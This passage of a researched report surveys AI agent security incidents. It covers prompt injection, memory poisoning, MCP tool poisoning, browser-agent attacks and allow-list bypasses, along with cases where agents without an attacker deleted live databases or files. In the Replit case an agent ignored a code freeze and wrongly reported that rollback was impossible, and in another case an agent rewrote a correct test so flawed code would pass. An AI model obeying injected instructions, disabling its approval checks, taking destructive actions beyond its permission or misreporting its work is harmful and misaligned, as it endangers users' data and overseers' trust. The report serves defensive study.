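3. Copilot follows the instructions, picks out sensitive material from the context window and writes it into the address of an image.
4. The employee's browser requests the image through a Microsoft service that it trusts, and the data reaches the attacker.

Microsoft had put all three conditions in place. The victim of the 2023 attack on Gmail through ChatGPT had switched on two plugins and asked about the attacker's page, whereas the EchoLeak victim only had to use Copilot as intended.

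Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim's report, and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The patch closed this route for getting data out of Copilot, but Copilot was still exposed to untrusted content, because an assistant that searches a mailbox has to read what strangers send.

Willison lists 17 such cases between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He worries more about users who combine tools themselves, since no single vendor controls the result.

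### Memories that an attacker writes

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit of commercial assistants, describes two forms of memory. Persistent memory stores facts about the user, and chat history lets the assistant draw on earlier conversations. Of the seven assistants the audit lists, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, only Mistral's has memory off by default.

In May 2024 Rehberger showed that a web page, image or document could make ChatGPT save false facts about its user. OpenAI closed his report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue, not a security flaw. In September he demonstrated a worse version in ChatGPT's Mac app. The planted memory made ChatGPT add an invisible image to its replies in every later conversation, leaking the user's messages through the image's address. The attack worked because the Mac app still lacked the image check that OpenAI had added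 to the web version. OpenAI then fixed the leak, but attackers could still plant memories through outside content. Users had to notice the "Memory updated" message and delete bad entries themselves.

Gemini had some protection against saving memories because of instructions in a document, but in February 2025 Rehberger got around it by delaying when the instruction took effect. He used a document with an instruction to save a false memory if the user later replied with a word such as "yes". That reply made it seem that the user had approved the action, and Gemini recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat. Google judged both the likelihood and the impact to be low. The remaining protection was a notification to the user when Gemini saved a memory.

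The same trick worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document about Albert Einstein that made Copilot write the requested summary and then ask whether it had been helpful. Either answer made Copilot store a malicious rule. The user got a good summary and had no reason to suspect the question.

Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, explain why a defence that treats outside text as untrusted can miss such attacks. The software may apply that defence when the assistant first reads the document, but once the rule is in memory, it can return in a later session as trusted guidance, and deleting the document no longer helps. To prevent this, the software would have to control what enters memory and track where each entry came from.

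### How often a false memory works

A poisoned memory does harm only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it later and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step on six models. It used 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or code, with a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the assistant's behaviour, such as a preference for one brand, and in 200 it concerned actions, such as where to upload files. One language model wrote and revised a reusable attack text while another criticised its failures.

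When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false behaviour memories and 91.5% of the action memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the behaviour memories and 6.5% of the action memories. In new sessions without the original document, the system retrieved the planted memory at least 90% of the time when the user's request was related to it. Models acted on a retrieved behaviour memory in 42–85% of related conversations and on an action memory in 60–89%.

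For GPT-5.5 and behaviour memories, the three rates were 99.8%, 92% and 54%, which multiply to about 50%. The reported end-to-end rates for related requests range from 41% to 73.9% for behaviour memories and from 3% to 66% for action memories. The 3% probably comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely saved the action memories. When the request was unrelated to the memory, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

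Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in 22. The attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so these results confirm that the problem exists in real products but give little indication of how often it occurs.

A written instruction not to form memories from outside content cut the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Pro saved behaviour memories from 88.6% to zero. A similar instruction lowered GPT-5.5's rate only to 94.6%. An optimised version held Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the team rewrote the attack with knowledge of the defence. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the team set up its surrounding software the way Anthropic or Google does.

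Ordinary use weakens a planted memory but doesn't reliably remove it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that first filled the memory with harmless conversations, the planted content still reached later tasks in four of five memory systems. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested hostile rules already stored by Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. After several harmless interactions, the attack's success rate fell from 96.7% to 93.3% in calendar tasks and from 86.7% to 50% in form-filling tasks.

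### Instructions in an agent's own files

Coding agents often keep their memory in plain text files. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex loads AGENTS.md. These files hold the user's standing instructions and may refer the agent to further notes. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026) studied what happens once such a file contains a hostile instruction, for instance because the user copied someone else's configuration from the internet.

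They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three instructions: to make every new program print the user's private login key, to install an old software package with known flaws, or to recommend a particular credit card. They then gave the agent an ordinary task, ten times for each combination. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Model | Expose the key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the card |
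|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With ten trials each, small differences mean little, and the three instructions were in different files, so the columns do not rank the goals by danger. GPT-5.2's zero also understates its susceptibility, because the model accepted the instruction to install the package but left the installation to the user. In one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

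In every trial, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key but left the instruction in place. When it spotted the credit card rule, it told the user and offered to delete it, which is reasonable caution with someone else's files. But the rule then remained for the next session, which might use a weaker model. An attack can also become more effective from one session to the next. In a separate two-session run, Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones, apparently because in the second session it found the hostile code in a program it had already written and took it for normal practice.

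Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make the agents overwrite these files through outside text, though they tried this only in early exploration and report no rates. Researchers at Cisco took another route, using a malicious software package to alter Claude Code's separate, automatically managed memory. The change survived restarts and affected every project. Anthropic patched that route in version 2.1.50, but the patch does not protect files that users and agents are meant to edit.

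### False memories with no attacker

Memory can also mislead an agent when nobody is attacking it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined suggestions that two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had made and the user had never answered. Of the suggestions that ended up in memory, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an Opus 4.7 agent that had saved a note after deleting a scratch file. On a later job, it removed a step that restricted access to a storage account, without asking, which let every reader of the account open confidential safeguarding files. It acted unsafely in all ten trials with the note. In another test, an agent had repaired ten outdated software tests and noted that it should fix the test and leave the code alone. It then encountered a program that wrongly let unknown users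 delete things, and rewrote the correct test to permit this. Both notes were true of the earlier task but wrong as general rules, and neither contained hostile text that a filter could detect.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

Before Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, developers who wanted to connect a model to a new service usually had to write a separate connection for each application. The protocol replaced these with one standard. The application, such as Claude's desktop app or a code editor, contains a client, and each outside service has a server. The server may run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet.

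When the client connects to a server, it requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs, and the application puts these into the model's context window. When the model outputs a tool call, the client passes it to the right server and returns the result. A user can connect several servers at once, and the tool descriptions and results from all of them go into the same context window.

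A model may follow a tool's description as an instruction, even though a programmer would read it as documentation. ChatGPT did this with plugin descriptions in 2023. Those plugins at least came through OpenAI's store, whereas anyone can publish an MCP server and users can install it from anywhere.

### Tool poisoning

In April 2025 the Swiss company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack it called tool poisoning. It wrote a tool that added two numbers, with instructions for the model hidden in the tool's description. When the code editor Cursor used the tool, its model read the user's private login key and passed it to the tool's server as an extra input. Cursor asked for approval first, but its window didn't show the whole input, so the user would have thought they were approving only the addition.

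A malicious description can also alter how the model uses other tools. In a second demonstration, a description from one server made the model send emails to the attacker through a different, trustworthy email server. The model never had to call the malicious tool. A server can also show a harmless description until the user approves it, then change it.

Invariant released a scanner that looks for suspicious tool descriptions and detects changes made after the user first approved them. Showing the full description and input before a tool runs also helps, if the user reads them. These measures can catch known tricks and later changes, but the model must read a tool's description to use it, so a malicious description that goes undetected can still influence the model. Chu found no benchmark up to April 2026 that tested attacks lasting across sessions, which left no standard way to compare how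 well defences handled a server that waits before attacking.

### The GitHub issue

In May 2025 Invariant Labs showed that an agent could leak private data even when the MCP server it used was not malicious. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and write in the user's code repositories. In a public repository, the attacker posted an issue that looked like a normal request for work. Chang and colleagues describe how, when the user asked the agent to deal with the issue, it fetched information from private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one.

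This meets Willison's condition with a single server, which could read private repositories, take in strangers' issues and publish text. The user's login permitted each operation, so GitHub had no broken check to repair. Invariant recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. GitHub later added an optional mode that withholds public content from people who lack permission to change the repository. Both measures narrow the agent's permissions and remove this route for people who use them, but they make the agent somewhat less useful to projects that depend on strangers' bug reports.

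### Altered servers and ordinary bugs

A server can also do harm through its code alone. In September 2025 Koi Security, the company that later audited OpenClaw's skills, reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send email through the service Postmark. Fifteen versions had worked as advertised, but the next one added a line that secretly copied every email to the package's author. The attack required no mistake by the model, and a scan of the tool descriptions would not have detected it. After the package disappeared from the public registry, people who had installed it still had to delete it from their machines and change any passwords they had emailed.

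Other failures were ordinary programming errors. In July 2025, the security company JFrog found that mcp-remote, a program that connects local applications to remote servers, could let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer as soon as the program connected to it. Version 0.1.16 fixed this. Anthropic's MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, accepted commands without checking who sent them, so a web page could run code on the computer of a developer who visited it. Version 0.14.1 added the check.

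A patch works well for bugs like these because a programmer can write a rule that rejects the bad input, and every updated copy then follows it. A programmer can't write such a rule for tool poisoning or the GitHub attack, because the same sentence in an issue or a tool description may be an attack in one case and what the user wanted the agent to read in another.

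## What went wrong when coding agents could run commands and change files?

An agent with a shell can reach GitHub and most other services without an MCP server. A shell is a text interface for starting programs, moving files and contacting other computers. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot use one on the programmer's own machine, generally with the programmer's own access. That access often includes tokens, which are long strings that work as passwords for programs and that developers tend to leave in files. Other coding agents, such as Google's Jules, work on a copy of the user's code on a computer in the cloud.

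Most of these products ask before doing something risky. Rehberger (2025) found in *Agentic ProbLLMs* that Claude Code asked before running a command that contacts a web address, but not before one that prints the user's name. Users can adjust how often it asks, and Fortune (2026) reports that some let it decide more for itself, partly to save time.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company community SaaStr, was testing it when its agent ran a command that pushed changes to his live database and wiped it. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the written rule that the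 agent admitted breaking, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after some queries came back empty. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent rated the damage 95 out of 100. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version, but he later wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. Hackaday reported that no rollback existed and everything was lost, apparently relying on the agent's answer.

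The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the report. The agent's claim that it panicked also deserves suspicion, because a model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible story whether or not it matches the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code. He also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The freeze was an instruction that the agent could ignore. Separate databases protect the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction, provided it has no login for the live database.

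### Gemini CLI's missing folder

That same month Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files from one of his coding folders. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes him describing himself as a "curious product manager", not a developer.

The agent tried to create a new folder, and when the command failed, it carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file may have replaced the one before. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* records that the moves overwrote all but one file and that attempts to undo them reportedly failed. The agent then wrote that it had failed Gupta "completely and catastrophically". It is unclear whether Google changed the tool in response.

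The agent needed to check that the folder existed before continuing. A stricter rule would not have helped, because nobody had forbidden it to move the files. Anthropic had warned that Claude sometimes made the same mistake in computer use, assuming that a click had worked.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS and the company that hosted its data have both given detailed accounts, which makes this the best-documented case of the year.

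In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when it ran into a login mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds and used a token the agent had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete data.

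The backups stored with the volume disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane's staff rebuilt bookings from payments, calendars and emails. He wrote his account before Railway recovered the data.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, although the deletion had made them look unavailable. Crane claimed that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

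The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution because some of the story came from the chatbot. Railway's account confirms the token and the command, but nothing outside the agent's text confirms the guess. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. The rule mentioned only commands for git, which tracks versions of code, so an agent reading it literally could have treated deleting a volume as allowed.

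Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours, so that an "overeager agent" could not destroy data with one request. Railway already had safer ways for agents to connect, with short-lived logins and a fixed set of tools, but the PocketOS agent bypassed them using a shell and a token it had found. Making deletions reversible protects the data however an agent connects.

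### Later deletions

Newer models made similar mistakes. In *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk. When the agent cleaned out the test area, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the git history that could have restored them. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If it is accurate, the agent was trying to follow the instruction but mistook originals for copies.

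In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells security products, counts 188 reported cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because people don't generally report the tasks that went well.

### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can produce so many approval requests that users stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If a job took 200 commands and the user spent ten seconds on each, approvals would take more than half an hour, and nearly all of the commands would be harmless. Users can respond by approving every request without reading it or by turning the requests off, and either way they no longer check for harmful commands.

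Reading the command carefully may not be enough either. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to remove duplicate cloud resources. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, from his newsletter Alexey On Data, explains that the agent first deleted them one at a time. It then proposed using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems from a written description, because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and didn't stop it. The command destroyed the database, the network and everything else that ran his course website.

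Grigorev had followed the agent's argument and agreed with it. He believed the command would remove only the new resources, and the agent's message gave him no reason to doubt that. A list of what the command was about to delete would have helped him more than another request for permission.

### Fifteen products, similar weaknesses

The deletions so far involved no attacker. In August 2025 Rehberger, who had earlier turned Claude's computer-use test against its own machine, published a series called the Month of AI Bugs. The index, Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, lists 29 posts covering 15 named products, most of them coding agents. Grouped by the titles of the posts, the main failures were these:

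| Failure | Products |
|---|---|
| Leaked private data | ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf, Cline |
| Ran an attacker's commands or gave up control | ChatGPT Codex, Amp, OpenHands, GitHub Copilot, Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Kiro |
| Followed text invisible to people | Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf |
| Opened the agent's machine to the internet | Devin, Manus |

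Rehberger describes a common sequence in which hostile text, perhaps in a code file or a GitHub issue, turns the model into a confused deputy, and the tool then runs without anyone approving it. Chu reaches a similar conclusion from the research literature, tracing every surveyed attack on agents' tools to "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that an agent trusts a stranger's words as if they came from its user.

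The series came from one researcher testing similar attacks on products he chose, so it doesn't measure how often such products fail. But Rehberger found that hostile text written for one agent often worked on others without changes, which shows that the weakness wasn't one company's programming error.

Some failures also came from a model that several products shared. Jules followed instructions written in invisible Unicode characters. Rehberger had reported this behaviour to Google in February 2024, and he found it again in Gemini 3. He argued that because Google had not fixed it in the model, every application built on Gemini had to filter out the characters itself.

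### Why lists of safe commands failed

To reduce the number of questions it asked users, Claude Code could run commands on an allow-list without permission. Rehberger found that one of these commands could send data out inside a DNS lookup, the kind of leak that Check Point later found in ChatGPT's sandbox. Hostile text in a project could therefore make Claude read a secret and send it to the attacker. Claude sometimes refused when the address belonged to a known security-testing service, but an ordinary address always worked. Anthropic rated the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, as high severity and fixed it within two weeks.

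Amazon Q Developer had the same flaw. It also let a file-searching command run without approval, although that command can start other programs. An allow-list that checks only a command's name misses this risk, because a command can be harmless or dangerous depending on its options. A developer can block each dangerous option as researchers find it, but common commands have many options and weren't designed to resist a hostile user.

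A flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, let attackers bypass the command check altogether. Copilot could write files in a project without asking, including the file that held its own settings. Hostile text could make it turn off the approval requirement and then run any command. Microsoft fixed this in its August 2025 updates. Rehberger found the same kind of flaw in Kiro and Amp, and noted that where two agents share a project, one can alter the other's settings. Asking before every change to a settings file prevents this kind of attack, but gives the user one more question to answer.

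Rehberger generally advises assuming that an agent may act against its user and enforcing limits outside the model. For instance, letting the agent's machine look up only approved domain names would have stopped the Claude Code leak even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions.

### Tampered tools

An attacker can also tamper with the software that developers install. In July 2025 someone added a hostile prompt to the public source code of Amazon Q Developer's extension for the VS Code editor, and Amazon shipped it to users. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew that version and said an error in the added code had kept the prompt from running. This incident was separate from the flaws Rehberger found in the same product.

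The next month attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools. When a developer installed one, its code looked for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q agents on the computer and started them with approvals switched off. It asked them to find files likely to contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets, then posted stolen data to GitHub. Because their code was already running on the machine, the attackers could instruct an agent directly instead of tricking it into reading a hostile page.

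Rehberger ended his series with AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that combined prompt injection with this kind of spread. A developer's agent reads an infected project and runs the attacker's program, which adds the hostile text to the developer's other projects and uploads them. Anyone who then opens one of those projects with a vulnerable agent spreads the virus further. The text had separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro. Rehberger required manual approval for each step of the spread and used only demonstration projects. The flaws it used in those four products have since been fixed, but the design would work with any new flaw that lets a project's text run code.

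### Finding where an attack came in

After an attack, the owner has to find and remove the hostile text, or the agent may read it again. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, show that this is hard because an agent's logs record steps such as a search or a plan, but often not the exact operation in the code that brought the text in. In one of their examples, a research agent produced a report with false information. The log pointed to a poisoned document collection, but any of 1,518 operations in the program could still have been the entry point, and checking them by hand would have taken hours.

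Their tool, Origin, links each operation to the kind of step it serves, so an analyst can search only the relevant ones. They tried it on eight attacks against five open-source applications and found the entry point every time, with two to four queries per attack. Three of the applications write code. In aider, the hostile text came in through a code file, and in MetaGPT, through a specification that one agent wrote for another and an attacker then altered. In SWE-agent, it was hidden in a GitHub issue and led the agent to add a delay of 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) before the software displayed anything.

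The attacks appear to be staged, and Origin's own designers tested it on eight cases, so it may do worse on others. It also works only on applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues leave out agents like OpenClaw, in which the model chooses each step as it runs. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor work in much the same way, so their users still have to piece an incident together from logs, server records and what the agent writes about itself.

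## What went wrong when agents worked inside a user's own browser?

Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, and users had to log in to a site there before the agent could use their account. In an agentic browser, the agent works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to email, work and bank accounts. Users usually ask it about a page or give it a task through a side panel. Perplexity released the agentic browser Comet in July 2025. Within weeks, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, showed that an attacker could use a Reddit comment to take over a Comet user's Perplexity account.

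### The same-origin policy

Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading or changing another site's pages. An origin is the combination of a site's domain, protocol and port. If someone has their bank open in one tab and a malicious site in another, the malicious site can't read their balance. The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many do with advertisements.

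The same-origin policy restricts websites but not the user, who can copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent can do much the same. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) explains that these products keep a history of the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses. Text from a bank's page can therefore still be in the context window when the agent reaches a hostile site. If that site contains a prompt injection, the agent may type the bank's text into the site. The browser doesn't block this because no code from the hostile site has accessed the bank's page.

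*Mind the Web*, a June 2025 paper, had described this weakness before Brave's attack. It pointed out that agents bypass the policy entirely, and that an attacker doesn't need to steal a login if the agent can act in accounts the user already has open.

### A Reddit comment in Comet

Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that Brave reported to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. The user opened a Reddit post with hidden instructions in one of its comments and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address, had Perplexity send a login code to it, opened the user's Gmail and read the code. It then posted the address and code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could collect them.

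The user had only asked Comet for a summary and did nothing after clicking the summary button. The attacker needed only the ability to post a comment, not a website of their own. The button gave the agent access to the user's email as well as the page.

Chaikin and Sahib asked why a browser should be able to open someone's email when the task is to summarise a Reddit discussion. They recommended separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing so nobody could start it by accident. They also wanted the browser to check the agent's actions against the user's request and to ask the user immediately before sending an email.

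Perplexity introduced a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was gone, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then found that the flaw still wasn't fully fixed and reported it again. Brave had a commercial interest in the comparison because it was developing a competing agent, Leo, but Perplexity had acknowledged the flaw.

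Brave published more findings on 21 October. Willison noted that its post left unclear whether the vendors had fixed the two bugs it described.

### The first weeks of Atlas

OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, that same day. Within hours, people showed that a few words in a Google Doc could change the browser's behaviour, according to CyberGuy's *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. One demonstration only made the assistant print "Trust No AI".

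Other findings were more serious. The security company NeuralTrust found that Atlas could mistake text resembling a web address for a request from the user. Futurism's *Barred Out* reported that an attacker might use this to make the agent delete files in bulk from the user's Google Drive. NeuralTrust advised OpenAI to have Atlas reject ambiguous addresses instead of passing them to the agent. Datamation's *OpenAI Atlas Browser Security Flaw Lets Hackers Attack* (2025) reported that another company, LayerX, found that attackers could use Atlas to plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

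OpenAI had expected this kind of trouble, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company was "very thoughtfully researching and mitigating" the risk (Fortune, 2025). Atlas's agent mode could not run code in the browser, according to the OpenAI help page cited in Futurism's *Agent Grift*, and it could see the user's personal pages only after the user switched it to a logged-in state. Sahib claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations for Atlas. In December, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist (Nolan, 2025, in Fortune).

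### Seven browsers tested

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated data theft across sites in January, but did not name the products because their vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) named the seven browsers they tested in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. The two University of Washington researchers set up test pages on separate domains, with harmless facts such as which animals a fictional Alice liked. In late January and early February, they manually gave the browsers' agents a set of questions and requests to find out what each agent could read, whether it would act on a page and what it remembered.

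The researchers asked each agent to do what a page instructed, as a simple check on whether it would take orders from a website, and did not try to invent clever injections.

| Agent | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
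| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four met the conditions for getting round the same-origin policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a working attack against Atlas. A page made the agent read a framed page from another site and enter its contents in a form that sent them to the attacker. They also made the attack work in reverse, with a frame stealing from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying because most sites with private data restrict other sites from framing them, but an email page might well show a third party's advertisement in a frame.

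OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt-injection attack. But the study tested what would stop the theft once an injection had succeeded, and in Atlas nothing did. The other three agents were protected mainly by their models' refusals, and refusing one plainly worded request is weak evidence that a model would resist a skilled attacker.

Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox sent its agent only the text of the main page, after the user clicked a button, and displayed the prompt it sent. University of Washington researchers called it the least risky browser tested and also the most limited. Copilot in Edge could read every open tab without asking, but it couldn't type into a page, which closed the route used against Atlas. The tests could not always tell whether an agent lacked an ability or its model declined to use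 it. The difference matters because an attacker may find wording that overcomes a refusal but can't use wording to gain access that the browser withholds from the agent.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly warned against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. It had permission to work on every site and could run its own code in any page or frame, so a hijacked Claude could do almost anything on a site that the site itself could. The extension also read passwords displayed only as dots, as did Atlas in its logged-in state.

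Data could also cross between sites without any injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, gathered from earlier chats and pages. An agent might also recognise a fake bank site as fraudulent, then weeks later use the phone number it remembers from that site as the bank's.

Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, and Microsoft's browser was among the safer ones. However, Lee, Keum and colleagues also concluded in *Site Isolation is Dead* that agents undermine the barriers between sites. Their paper is about site isolation, browsers' practice of handling pages from different sites in separate processes.

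### Zenity's attacks

Zenity, an AI agent security company, developed the working injections that the Washington study had left out. In March 2026 it showed that a calendar invitation could hijack Comet when the user asked the agent to accept it. The agent read files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker, while giving the user the expected response. A second version went through the user's unlocked password manager and could take over the whole account. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* reported that Perplexity had fixed the underlying problem before Zenity published.

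Perplexity's fix blocked the agent from opening local files, but Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes two ways around it. The coding agents' lists of safe commands had similar gaps.

On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Zenity presented more than 20 issues in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. These are some of the results it reported:

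| Agent | What Zenity made it do |
|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Share the user's entire Google Drive and help take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts, starting from one email |
| Gemini in Chrome | Delete live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account |
| Copilot in Edge | Leak the user's browsing history and corrupt a database on their computer |
| Comet | Give the attacker full control of the computer |
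| Atlas | Add the attacker to a private GitHub repository |

In another attack, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden instructions on the linked page made the agent open the user's WhatsApp account and send every contact the same invitation to sign up. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* explains that this spread the attack from one user to their contacts. The attack did not rely on a flaw in WhatsApp, since the agent sent the messages from the user's own logged-in account. The hidden instructions were hard to separate from the real task because they appeared on the page the user had sent the agent to.

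Zenity judged Atlas the best protected of the products it tested, although Atlas was the only agent that obeyed the page in the Washington check. Both results can be right. Resisting a researcher's plain request is easier than resisting an attack designed for that product, and Zenity spent much more effort on its attacks. Its results for Edge also go beyond what Copilot could do in the Washington tests, where it could not act on pages. Zenity has a product to sell, and its demonstrations don't measure how often the attacks work or whether criminals use them.

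*PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), the abstract of a talk by Zenity's co-founder, calls the access behind these attacks "design choices, not vulnerabilities". CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some vendors issued fixes, while others replied that their products were working as intended.

### The order that Atlas could not place

Zenity also got Atlas to put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket and add the attacker's delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, so the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

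NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* explains that Rufus, which had not been hacked, answered what looked like a genuine customer request. OpenAI's safeguard covered Atlas's own attempt to buy but did not stop Atlas from sending a chat message with the same effect. Rufus had no sign that the message came from someone else's agent. Each company could test its own assistant thoroughly and still miss this failure, because it occurs only when the two interact. Amazon could prevent it by requiring the customer to approve a purchase outside the chat, in a way that a browser agent can't imitate.

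### Logins, blocked sites and confirmations

Atlas's logged-out mode reduces what an attacker can reach, but the logged-in setting persists once the user selects it. Many tasks people want from such an agent, such as sorting email, also need a login. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks. That block would not have helped in Zenity's attack, which began in the user's inbox and reached accounts it evidently didn't cover.

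Google's design for Gemini in Chrome, which restricts the agent to sites related to the task, comes closest to restoring the old boundary. However, Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not tell how Google decides which sites are related or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

Several products ask the user before acting, which can cause the same approval fatigue as in coding agents. Zenity says its attack on Claude worked even in the mode that asks for approval. Attackers can also forge a confirmation. In July 2026, Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome did not check whether a real person had clicked to start its built-in tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, silently if the user had turned on "Act without asking". The user would first have to install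 that extension. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could also manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

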